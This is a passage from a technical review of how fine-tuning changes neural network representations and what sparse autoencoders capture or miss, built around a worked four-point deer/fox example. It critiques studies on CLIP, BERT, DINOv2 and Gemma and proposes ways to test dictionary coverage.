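However, nearly all of this agreement follows from the labels. Suppose both networks have collapsed completely, with class means in a simplex, so that one represents every image of class $c$ as $\mu_c$ and the other as $\nu_c$. After centring, any $K-1$ of each network's class means are linearly independent and the remaining one is minus their sum, so some linear map sends each $\mu_c$ to the matching $\nu_c$, and the first $K-1$ correlations are exactly 1. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels would also agree perfectly on their training images.

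Wang and Palmer also compared predictions on new images. On CIFAR-100, the two networks were 75.7% and 76.0% accurate, and both were right on 69.2% of images, compared with about 57.5% if their errors had been independent. The same images therefore tend to be easy for both networks, but this agreement still concerns the labels. It also doesn't require collapse, since two networks trained on a small-image version of ImageNet did not collapse on its 1,000 classes but were right on almost exactly the same images (56.8% and 56.5% accurate, with both right on 56.4%).

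One could test for agreement beyond the labels by subtracting the class mean from every representation and repeating the analysis on the residuals, using new images. The correlations would stay high if both networks still separated fawns from stags, but would drop if only arbitrary differences remained.

### Easy names and complete accounts

These scores describe individual features and don't measure how much of the representation the features capture together. ViT-B had the most interpretable latents overall, but its SAE reproduced only 72% of the variance in the model's patch vectors, compared with 90% for SigLIP, whose descriptions fitted worst. Participants also saw only about 1,300 of ViT-B's 7,680 latents, all chosen because they helped predict ImageNet classes.

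Latents can account for a high share of the variance and still miss a distinction in the representation. In the four-point example, latents for "deer" and "fox" would be easy to name and would account for 99% of the variance, but they would leave out the difference between day and night. If training had removed that difference, the same two names would describe the representation completely. People would find the latents equally easy to name in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, the wildlife group would have to examine what remains after subtracting the latents.

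## Sparse autoencoders on classifiers before and after fine-tuning

An SAE trained on the wildlife group's fine-tuned model may have no latent for day or night. Fine-tuning may have removed the difference, or a latent for it may not have reduced the SAE's training loss enough to be learned. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what an SAE learns from classes that have nearly collapsed.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies the objective

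$$\min_{W,b,z}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x-b-Wz\|^2+p\sum_j z_j\Big],\qquad z_j\ge 0,\quad \|w_j\|=1.$$

This is the usual SAE objective with an L1 penalty of weight $p$, an offset $b$ shared by all inputs, and a unit-length direction $w_j$ for each latent. Without the unit-length constraint, the SAE could avoid the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations. Dorrell assumes every input has the best possible activations, so the theory describes an ideal that a real encoder may not reach.

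### One latent per class, or one per subclass

Suppose first that the classes have collapsed completely, with every deer at $(1,0)$ and every fox at $(-1,0)$. With $b=0$ and one latent pointing at each class, the loss on a deer is $(1-z)^2+pz$, which is smallest at $z=1-p/2$. The penalty makes the activation slightly too small and leaves an error of length $p/2$. Dorrell shows that adding latents to a locally optimal dictionary can't reduce the loss if no error is longer than $p/2$. Two latents are therefore enough, even if the SAE has thousands.

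In the four-point example, the same two latents leave out the heights of $\pm0.1$ that mark day and night. They would still explain 99.0% of the variance if the penalty didn't shrink the activations.

An SAE could represent the time of day by adding two latents at right angles to the class latents, one pointing up and one pointing down. The height of a day picture adds $(0.1-z)^2+pz$ to the loss. This is smallest at $z=0.1-p/2$ if that number is positive and at $z=0$ otherwise, so the day latent switches on only if $p<0.2$. It then lowers the loss by $(0.1-p/2)^2$ for each day picture.

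The L1 penalty is lower with four latents, one for each combination of species and time of day. The latent for deer by day points at $(1,0.1)$ and the one for deer by night at $(1,-0.1)$, so the cosine between them is $0.99/1.01\approx0.98$. Each picture needs only one latent, whose activation before shrinkage is the length of the vector, about 1.005. With separate species and time latents, the activations are the sizes of the vector's two components, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1.

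| Penalty weight $p$ | One latent per class | Separate species and time latents | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0299 | 0.0218 | 0.0200 |
| 0.1 | 0.1075 | 0.1050 | 0.0980 |
| 0.3 | 0.2875 | 0.2875 | 0.2790 |

The table gives the objective per picture. The combined latents do best in every row, including the last, where separate time latents stay off. This agrees with Dorrell's condition, because the class latents leave an error of $(p/2,\pm0.1)$ on a deer, which is longer than $p/2$ however small the height is. An ideal dictionary with enough latents would always split the deer, unless the two kinds of deer lay in exactly the same direction from $b$.

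A real SAE's encoder makes this harder. The latent for deer by day must be near 1 at height $+0.1$ and zero at height $-0.1$, so its encoder needs a vertical weight of at least about $1/0.2=5$. For example, $\text{ReLU}(0.5x_1+5x_2)$ gives 1 for deer by day and 0 for the other three groups. The separate species and time latents need no weight above 0.5. If further training shrank the heights to $\pm0.01$, the weight for a combined latent would rise to 50. Vertical noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would then shift the activation by about 1, as much as the signal itself.

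Fine-tuning also shrinks the benefit of splitting, which is roughly the square of the height, from about 0.01 per picture to 0.0001. An SAE of limited width will then use its latents for larger variation elsewhere.

TopK SAEs have no penalty weight, but their limits on active latents and dictionary size have a similar effect. If each picture can activate only one latent, a dictionary with two entries represents the classes, while one with four can represent all the combinations exactly.

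### How the usual scores can improve while coverage falls

*Coverage* here means the share of a representation's distinctions that the dictionary represents. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the species where they were but shrinks the heights from $\pm0.5$ to $\pm0.1$. The group trains an SAE with $p=0.3$ before and after fine-tuning. Each SAE has separate latents for species and for time of day, if it has time latents at all. A latent's class purity is the share of its activation that comes from its most common class.

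| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Active latents per picture | 2 | 1 |
| Average class purity of working latents | 75% | 100% |
| Latents for day and night | Both | Neither |
| Best linear probe for day or night | 100% | 100% |

The second SAE reconstructs better and uses fewer, purer latents. It also no longer represents the time of day, although a probe can still decode it without error. Reconstruction improves because the part the SAE leaves out is now small compared with the total variance. Sparsity and purity improve because the latents that fired for both species have stopped firing.

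The change would barely lower a similarity score between the two representations. In this example, their *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is 0.97. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the same inputs in two models, and it is 1 when the representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

The example assumes that the SAE settles on separate latents, although combined ones would give a lower loss. This can happen because the separate latents satisfy Dorrell's first-order conditions for a stable solution. The later dictionary, which leaves out the height, also satisfies them. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, an unused latent also gets no gradient, so it cannot start representing the height.

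Class purity means even less when training rewards it directly. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, train an SAE on CLIP's image representations together with a table that assigns latents to ImageNet classes. Besides reconstruction, they reward a high value of

$$s_c(x)=\frac{|S(x)\cap F_c|}{|S(x)|},$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of latents active on image $x$ and $F_c$ the set assigned to its class. (Training uses a smooth version of this.) They point out that the score is a precision, not a recall, because an image doesn't have to activate everything its class owns. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to find and edit the latents belonging to a known class.

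But in the four-point example, a dictionary with one latent per class gets a perfect score even though it represents neither subclass. A dictionary with one latent per combination, which represents both, gets the same score. If the wildlife group trained such an SAE and found clean deer and fox latents, it would have learned very little about its classifier.

### Split hierarchies and wrong solutions

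Dorrell's conditions also predict which kinds of subclass an SAE will handle badly. Roughly, two latents can stay separate if each still covers its full range while the other is off. Latents for day and deer meet this condition because half of the fox pictures are also from daytime. A fawn latent would never fire while the deer latent was off, so fawn and deer do not meet it.

An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a general deer latent and a fawn latent that fires on a subset of the same pictures. It may instead have one latent for fawns and one for adults (*feature splitting*), or a latent that looks like a general deer latent but doesn't fire on fawns (*absorption*). Either can happen even if the network represents the hierarchy correctly. If an SAE has a general deer latent before fine-tuning and several narrower ones afterwards, the network's concept of a deer hasn't necessarily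 changed.

Similarly, distinctions that cut across the labels are easier for an SAE to omit without leaving a trace in its latents. A property can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely across the inputs where each latent is off, as the time of day does. A property found only within one class can't stay there as cleanly. For example, if the dictionary has a deer latent but no fawn latent, the optimal deer direction tilts towards fawns.

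In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) ask whether training finds the right dictionary even when one exists. They assume that each representation is a sum of a few true features, each with its own direction. When the SAE has more latents than there are true features, many dictionaries give the same reconstruction, and some reconstruct perfectly without matching any true feature.

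They also prove that wrong stopping points are common. In their smallest example, two features lie at right angles. One latent responds to both and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other latent is dead. The reconstruction is poor, but the gradients are zero, so training can stop there.

To measure how well SAEs recover known features, Tang and colleagues built artificial representations from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with each feature absent 99% of the time. They gave each SAE 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched its direction with a similarity above 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features, so it missed about 150 even though it had 16 latents per feature. An SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty recovered none.

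The zero is probably too low, because the score compares true features with the *encoder's* directions, which can differ greatly from the decoder's. In the four-point example, the encoder $(0.5,5)$ picks out deer by day perfectly, but its cosine with the direction $(1,0.1)$ is only 0.20, so this score would count it as a miss.

Tang and colleagues improve recovery by *anchoring*, or tying some latents to directions known in advance. On the artificial data, anchoring raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the other features to 87.6%. On CLIP's representations of ImageNet, where the true features are unknown, they used class means both as anchors and to measure success. The average best match rose from 0.52 to 0.85, but this score measures alignment with classes, so a dictionary of accurate subclass latents could score poorly.

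### BERT and an aircraft classifier

*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) contains the most direct comparison. Nadipalli trained new SAEs on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT before and after fine-tuning. BERT was fine-tuned separately to classify film reviews as positive or negative, app reviews by star rating, and news headlines by topic, with about 25,000 examples in each dataset. The SAEs had 1,024 latents for BERT's 768-dimensional representations.

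In the pretrained model, the latents examined at layer 3 responded mostly to structural words such as prepositions and articles. After fine-tuning on film reviews, they responded to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director", and their activations reflected whether the sentiment was positive or negative. Nadipalli concludes that the early layers mostly keep general representations and that the last layer largely replaces them with task-specific ones. The claim about early layers fits the layer 3 results poorly, since the latents there were already task-specific after fine-tuning.

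The evidence that fine-tuning discards latents for general language is weak because Nadipalli interpreted only the three highest-variance latents in each SAE. Fine-tuning increases the variation that separates the labels, so latents for the task will tend to rank highest, and the latents for general language could still be among the other 1,021. Interpreting only the top latents can also miss a real loss. In the table for the wildlife group's SAEs, deer and fox are the two highest-variance latents both before and after fine-tuning, while day and night, which disappear, are further down the list.

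Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an image classifier only after fine-tuning. The classifier was a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy on test images. The SAE had 8,192 latents and explained 99.8% of the variance on test images. Its latents included ones for landing gear, cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

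A classifier fine-tuned on 70 labels therefore still represented parts not named in any label, which counts against a strong version of the erasure reading. However, Sharma took the vectors from a 7 × 7 grid before averaging. Parts can remain distinct in that grid even if the averaged vector used for classification has collapsed.

Several latents were specific to both a part and an aircraft family. One responded mostly to rear landing gear, but only on the Boeing 737, and another to areas around the wings and engines of the 747. They resemble the combined latents in the four-point example. Without an SAE on the pretrained model, we can't tell whether this mixture comes from fine-tuning or from the SAE's own tendency toward splitting.

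Although the dictionary explains 99.8% of the variance, it may have left out information that a probe could recover. In the four-point example, a dictionary of class latents would explain 99.8% of the variance if day and night were at heights of about $\pm0.045$. With vertical noise of 0.02, a probe would still distinguish day from night with nearly 99% accuracy.

### Reading a fine-tuned CLIP with its old dictionary

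Another approach is to train one SAE on the original model and apply it to the fine-tuned one, which avoids matching latents between two dictionaries. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuning its image encoder on ImageNet's labels for ten epochs. Their TopK SAE read the final vector that CLIP uses for classification and had 2,048 latents, with 16 active on each image.

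| Model | CKA with original | Variance unexplained | Active latents shared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning with an SAE penalty | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% |

After plain fine-tuning, on average about three of an image's 16 active latents were the same as in the original model. Morelli and colleagues describe this as the erasure of about 80% of the semantic concepts, but the experiment can't distinguish erased concepts from moved ones. Rotating the four points by 180 degrees, for example, would make every deer activate the fox latent. The overlap would fall to zero, even though the reconstruction would be as good as before and no information would be lost.

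Unexplained variance above 1 means that the SAE's error is larger than the spread of the representations around their mean, but that doesn't show a loss either. Moving all four points up by 1.1 would raise the class dictionary's unexplained variance from 0.01 to 1.21 without changing any of the distances between pictures.

Rotation alone can't lower CKA, so the fall to 0.40 shows that the relations between images changed. But enlarging the differences between classes can lower CKA even if every other distinction stays readable.

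Dorrell's tests give another reason to distrust an old dictionary on new representations. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On text like its training data, none of the 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most active latents violated the conditions for an optimal dictionary. Violations appeared on French, German and computer code, and they became more common when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from its own. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect. The wildlife group could use the same test to detect when its old dictionary no longer fits.

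Some evidence suggests that plain fine-tuning left most of CLIP's knowledge of common objects usable. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. With the original text classifier, a plainly fine-tuned model averaged 83.1% accuracy on four other image datasets, compared with 86.7% for the original model. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the loss of four-fifths of the model's concepts. However, Morelli and colleagues took the 83.1% figure from an earlier study, which may have used a different copy of the model from the one they examined with the SAE. Accuracy on classes such as cars and dogs is also weak evidence about features that nobody labelled.

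Their own method adds two penalties during fine-tuning. One discourages changes that the old dictionary can't represent, and the other discourages an image from activating latents that were off for it in the original model. The network can still strengthen or weaken latents that were already active. In one example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the schooner and pirate-ship latents were both still active, but the pirate-ship latent was stronger.

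This makes the changes easier to follow, but keeping more of the old latents hardly affected accuracy. On variants of ImageNet with altered images, accuracy averaged 64.6% with the SAE penalty and 64.5% with the simple penalty on any change. On the four other datasets, it averaged 87.8% with both. The gap was larger on new locations in iWildCam, a collection of trail-camera photographs, where the $F_1$ score averaged over species was 38.1 with the SAE penalty and 34.7 with the simple one. The SAE result had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs.

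The results also depend on the dictionary. When Morelli and colleagues changed its width or the number of active latents without retuning the penalties, accuracy on one set of difficult images fell from 52.6% to between 46.3% and 48.6%.

*From Weights to Concepts* seems to contradict the view that fine-tuning causes large changes, since it found that fine-tuning CLIP barely moved the main directions in the attention layers' weights. Differences in models and datasets may explain part of the disagreement. That study used a larger CLIP and three small datasets of flowers, pets and birds, and it examined only the last four layers, excluding their feed-forward parts.

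The two measurements can also give different results for the same network. Suppose a weight matrix passes on species at full strength and time of day at half strength, and fine-tuning reduces the second to a tenth. The matrix's singular vectors, the directions the study compared, stay the same because only the strength of one direction has changed. Yet this kind of change removed the day and night latents from the wildlife group's SAE. Stable directions are good evidence against wholesale replacement of concepts, but coverage depends on how strongly the network uses each direction.

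### Earlier layers and the September 2026 vision study

If collapse makes features harder to find, SAEs on earlier layers should do better than SAEs on the last layer. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result for DINOv2 on bird photographs, with SAE latents scored in two ways at four depths.

The *autointerpretability score* is the correlation between a latent's actual activations and the activations a language model predicts from an explanation of what the latent responds to. The language model writes this explanation using captions of small patches from some images, along with the latent's activations, and then predicts the activations on other images. The *monosemanticity score* measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other.

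| DINOv2 layer | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.397 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.297 |
| Final | 0.050 | 0.349 |

The best value of each score comes from an earlier layer, which Chiaburu and colleagues connect to research on neural collapse. But only layer 5 beats the final layer on both scores, and layer 8 is worse on both. If collapse towards the output caused the pattern, the final layer should have done worst. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the cause either, because DINOv2 learned from images without class labels. At most, the result suggests comparing several layers.

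Another problem is that the monosemanticity score, as Chiaburu and colleagues define it, averages over all pairs of images, including images that don't activate the latent. A latent that responds fully to 1% of images, all practically identical, scores about 0.0001, while one that responds fully to 50% of images, all just as similar, scores 0.25. The differences between layers may therefore reflect how often latents fire.

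Their main experiments are better evidence for a different claim, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable latents. They trained SAEs for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. Nearly all explained more than 90% of the variance, but the autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of these SAEs were barely sparse, though. The TopK ones could use about 2,450 latents at once to rebuild vectors of at most 768 numbers, so it isn't surprising that they reconstructed them well.

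### Checks for what a dictionary leaves out

None of these studies measured coverage in the same classifier before and after fine-tuning. The wildlife group could do so with its own pictures.

The group should first rescale both models' representations to the same total variance. The threshold $p/2$ is an absolute length, so a model with shorter vectors would otherwise lose latents just because of its scale. The group should then train SAEs on both models with the same width, images and number of active latents. It should repeat the training with several random seeds, because Stępień and colleagues cite evidence that different seeds produce substantially different dictionaries, and a latent that appears in only one run out of five is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

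The group should repeat the comparison at several layers, including the vector passed to the classifier. If the day latent disappears from the last layer but one remains in a middle layer, the network still computes the distinction but represents it more weakly near the output.

The next step is to subtract each class's mean representation and train another pair of SAEs on what remains. In the four-point example, this removes the horizontal coordinate and leaves only the heights. After rescaling to a variance of 1, the heights become $\pm1$, and the day latent switches on for any $p$ below 2, instead of only below 0.2. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If the heights had shrunk to $\pm0.01$ with vertical noise of 0.02, only a fifth of the remaining variance would come from day and night. The group should therefore keep only latents that also appear in an SAE trained on a separate half of the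 pictures.

For distinctions that it can label, the group should train probes on both models' representations, on each SAE's reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. Probing the error alone can mislead, because an L1 penalty makes every activation too small by $p/2$. Even a dictionary with a latent that correctly detects day therefore leaves a trace of the time of day in its error. It is more informative to compare the probes on the representation with those on the reconstruction.

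| Pretrained representation | Fine-tuned representation | Reconstruction of the fine-tuned one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Readable | The dictionary covers it, perhaps with several latents |
| Readable | Readable | Not readable | The SAE left it out |
| Readable | Not readable | Not readable | Fine-tuning removed it or made it too weak for the probe |

The group can only train probes for distinctions that someone has thought of. It can estimate how often it would miss other distinctions by planting some and counting how many the SAE finds, much as Tang and colleagues did with artificial features. The simplest way is to add a small shift in a chosen direction to a random half of the fine-tuned representations before training the SAE. Repeating this with shifts of different sizes shows how small a distinction the SAE can detect, but it doesn't test the fine-tuning.

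To test both together, the group could repeat the experiment with two merged species and check whether any latent separates them. The aircraft photographs that Sharma used would suit this test because they are also labeled by variant within each family. Someone could fine-tune on families without the variant labels, then compare how many variants have a matching latent before and after.

The planted groups should vary in rarity as well as size. Suppose $p=0.1$ and the SAE uses separate latents. Latents for day and night would lower the loss by $(0.1-0.05)^2=0.0025$ per picture. A latent for mange, which shifts one deer in fifty by the same distance, would lower it by only 0.00005 per deer picture. An SAE with few spare latents could therefore miss mange even if it found every planted distinction that splits the pictures in half.

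## Language models fine-tuned to generate text

Suppose the wildlife group also has thousands of ranger notes and fine-tunes a language model to turn each note into a short report. Training on example reports is still classification in a sense, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the class. If neural collapse applied here, every context in which the next token is "river" would have the same representation.

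Exact collapse is impossible when a context can continue in more than one way. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that more than half of the sequences in a popular collection of children's stories begin with "Once upon a time", and that only about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. When nothing precedes the phrase, the model computes the same representation for it each time, so this one vector belongs both to the class of contexts followed by a comma and to other classes. Two classes that share a vector can both shrink to a point only if they shrink to the same point, and then the model could not tell them apart.

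Contexts that never repeat cause a similar problem. The probability that the next word is "river" might be 60% after "The deer drank from the" and 90% after "The canoe drifted down the". Both contexts may be followed by "river" in the training text, but the last layer can give "river" a different probability in each only if their representations differ.

The representation also has to help with later words. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, and attention lets later positions use the vectors of earlier ones. If a ranger's note mentions a fox at night, the report may mention the darkness three sentences later, and training on that sentence rewards the model for keeping "night" available. A species classifier has no later sentence to write. (The final layer's vector serves only the next token, so collapse is more plausible there than in the middle of the network.)

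Wu and Papyan list further differences between their language models and the classifiers in which researchers first saw neural collapse. Their models predicted from a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens of very unequal frequency and had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few to arrange that many tokens in a simplex. The models also trained for at most ten passes through the data and never came close to zero error.

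They trained 230 small models on the stories. Wider models and longer training reduced their measure of within-class variance, and this measure closely tracked the loss on new text ($R^2 = 0.92$). But the measure is the variant of CDNV that falls when all the vectors get longer. Class means grew longer with width and training, which may account for part of the trend. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, $R^2$ was 0.19. The study didn't cover fine-tuning.

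### Variance within a token's contexts

Abrahao avoids the problem of scale by measuring shares of the total variance. For each token $c$, take all the positions in a text where $c$ comes next, and let $n_c$ be their number, $\mu_c$ their mean representation and $\sigma_c^2$ their variance. Then group the tokens into broad categories, with $N_k$ positions and mean $m_k$ in category $k$. The total variance is proportional to

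$$\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2+\sum_c n_c\,\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2+\sum_k N_k\,\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

The three sums measure variation among contexts with the same next token, among tokens in the same category, and among categories. Abrahao computed them at the second-to-last layer of 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using k-means to form ten categories. The table shows five of the models.

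| Model | Contexts of one token | Tokens in one category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the models, differences between contexts of the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance, and differences between categories accounted for 4–12%. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a single line. The shares barely changed when Abrahao included about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500. Larger models weren't consistently more or less collapsed than smaller ones.

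More training didn't steadily tighten the categories either. In the Pythia models, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to roughly 5–7% while predictions kept improving, and partly recovered in four of six model sizes. By contrast, the categories in an image classifier keep tightening when it is trained for a long time on fixed labels.

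Abrahao explains why some of this variation has to remain with a theorem called the *information floor*. Suppose a category contains only "river" and "stream". If context affects which of them is more likely, the difference between their scores has to change with context. The last layer computes this difference linearly, so the representations have to vary too. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of "river" within the category, $R$ an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors, and $I$ the information that context gives about the choice. The variance $D$ of the representations within the category then satisfies

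$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

If half the contexts make "river" 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely, then $\bar q=0.5$ and $I\approx0.37$ nats. With $R=1$, the bound requires a variance of at least 1.5. The true minimum in this example is about 4.8, so the bound is loose. If both words are equally likely in every context, $I$ is zero and so is the bound. Longer weight vectors also lower the bound, because they turn a small difference between representations into a large difference in score.

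Abrahao proves the floor only for categories of two tokens and conjectures it for larger ones. The theorem also doesn't explain why the largest share is as high as 79–91%. Across 286 pairs of tokens, the variance that the theorem constrains most directly was typically 21 times the minimum. The spread among the mean representations of tokens in a category closely tracked the information from context, but the total variance within a category did not. Abrahao suggests that the remaining variance stores context for the rest of the model's predictions. This is plausible, but these tests don't show it.

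All 14 models were pretrained, and Abrahao lists instruction-tuned models as still to be measured. Fine-tuning on example responses keeps the next-token objective, so the same reasons for variation apply, but the new data can change how much variation the objective requires. If every example report says "stream" and never "river", context no longer affects the choice and the floor for this pair falls to zero. The model may then lose the information it relied on to choose between the two words, unless another prediction requires it. More varied language in the reports would make this loss less likely.

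### Nearly parallel vectors with different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small, already instruction-tuned language model. Four separate runs trained it to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refuse harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and call software tools. The tool run used 50 examples and the others 2,000 each. Chopra compared representations of held-out text before and after each run, both directly and through an SAE trained on the original model. In these comparisons, a cosine of 1 means the direction did not change.

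| Task | Layer 7, representations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, representations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the representations hides large changes in meaning. But part of the gap may come from the way the two cosines treat the average representation. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset before it computes its latents, whereas the direct comparison subtracts nothing. Suppose 90% of a representation's squared length is the same for every input and fine-tuning leaves that part alone. If the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.96, the cosine between the parts that vary is

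$$\frac{0.96-0.90}{0.10}=0.6,$$

which is close to the lowest latent cosine in the table. The 90% is only an illustration, but a large constant part would make the representations look much more stable than they are.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effects. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* finds that similar-sized shifts during fine-tuning can leave models with very different general abilities.

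### Could the old SAE be misreading the new model?

If an SAE was trained only on the original model's representations, its latents might change after fine-tuning even if the features don't. Chopra's SAEs set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the latent off. Many such small shifts could greatly lower the latent cosine without changing anything a reader would call a concept.

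Chopra reports neither the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models nor the effect of random shifts of the same size, so misreading remains a possible explanation. The table contains some evidence that the size of the shift doesn't fully explain the change in the latents. At layer 22, the representations moved slightly more in the tool run than in the refusal run (0.976 compared with 0.980), but the latents changed much less (0.873 compared with 0.707). This evidence is weak because the two runs used different test texts, and the tool run used only 13.

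Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) test the question more directly in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. These results don't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the chat models generally had reinforcement learning as well.

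They then selected tokens whose representations in the two models had a cosine below 0.9, which was roughly 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. For these they calculated

$$\text{ER}=\frac{\|x_{\text{chat}}-\hat x_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

averaging the top and bottom over tokens, where $\hat x_{\text{chat}}$ is the old SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's representation. An SAE that missed the change entirely would usually have a ratio of at least 1. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary could express a good part of what had changed. This is the best evidence here against the idea that the SAE merely misreads its new inputs.

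The active latents, however, often differed. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each vector had 100 active latents, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that the features persist but fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they activate.

The overlap figures need a baseline to support this fully. A dictionary of 65,536 latents may contain several near-duplicates, and a small shift can replace one with another while the concept stays the same. Useful baselines would be the drop in overlap after a random shift of the same size, or between two similar contexts in one model. An old dictionary also can't contain a latent for a concept that first appeared in fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models reconstructed their activations about 9% better than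 the old SAEs did, even with a quarter as much training data, so the old dictionaries do miss something.

Galichin and colleagues also examined refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction, the average difference between the chat model's representations of harmful and harmless requests, and approximated it with 64 latents from the old SAE. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction, but adding it to the chat model's representations made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. A version built from the 64 latents that best separated the same requests in the base model produced almost no refusals, and the two sets shared only five latents. Such a specific effect on the chat model's output would be unlikely if the SAE were merely misrepresenting the model's activations. But the result covers only one behaviour in one small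 model, and the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 latents accounted for a quarter of the total change. They then put worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Of the 100 latents that prompting changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Since prompting doesn't alter the model's weights, misreading a fine-tuned model can't explain this overlap.

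Some latents may vary a lot under any intervention, which would also produce overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that the model got worse at mathematics when they switched off the latents that had changed most, while switching off random latents had little effect. But a random latent is inactive on most inputs, so switching it off usually changes nothing. A fairer control would switch off latents that are just as active but didn't change.

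### Small adapters and uneven transfer

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) argues that pretrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) poorly capture how LoRA's small added matrices (adapters) change a model's representations. Prasanth K trained four adapters for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with example responses, then subtracted the original model's representation of each token from the adapted model's. An existing SAE for the original model reconstructed these difference vectors with errors between 1.13 and 2.46 times the vectors' length. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 times that length.

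The comparison is unfair to the old SAE, which was trained to reconstruct whole representations rather than differences between them. Its decoder adds a fixed offset, so its output isn't zero even when every latent is off. An output of zero would give an error of 1, lower than any of the old SAE's errors. The error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were shortest, which is consistent with the offset causing much of it. A fairer test would run the old SAE on the original and adapted representations separately, then compare the difference between its two reconstructions with the true difference.

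Prasanth K also matched each new latent to the closest one in the old dictionary. The average cosine of these best matches was 0.071, almost exactly what random directions would give, since the largest of 16,384 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions averages about 0.067. The study describes 0.071 as slightly above the chance value of 0, but 0 is the expected cosine for a single random pair. Many of the new latents may have barely moved from their random starting positions. The study also found an average angle of 74° between the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries, whereas random subspaces of this size would average about 77°.

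These measurements don't show that the adapters created new features. The adapted models also gave the same answers as the original model on test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the study's main limitation.

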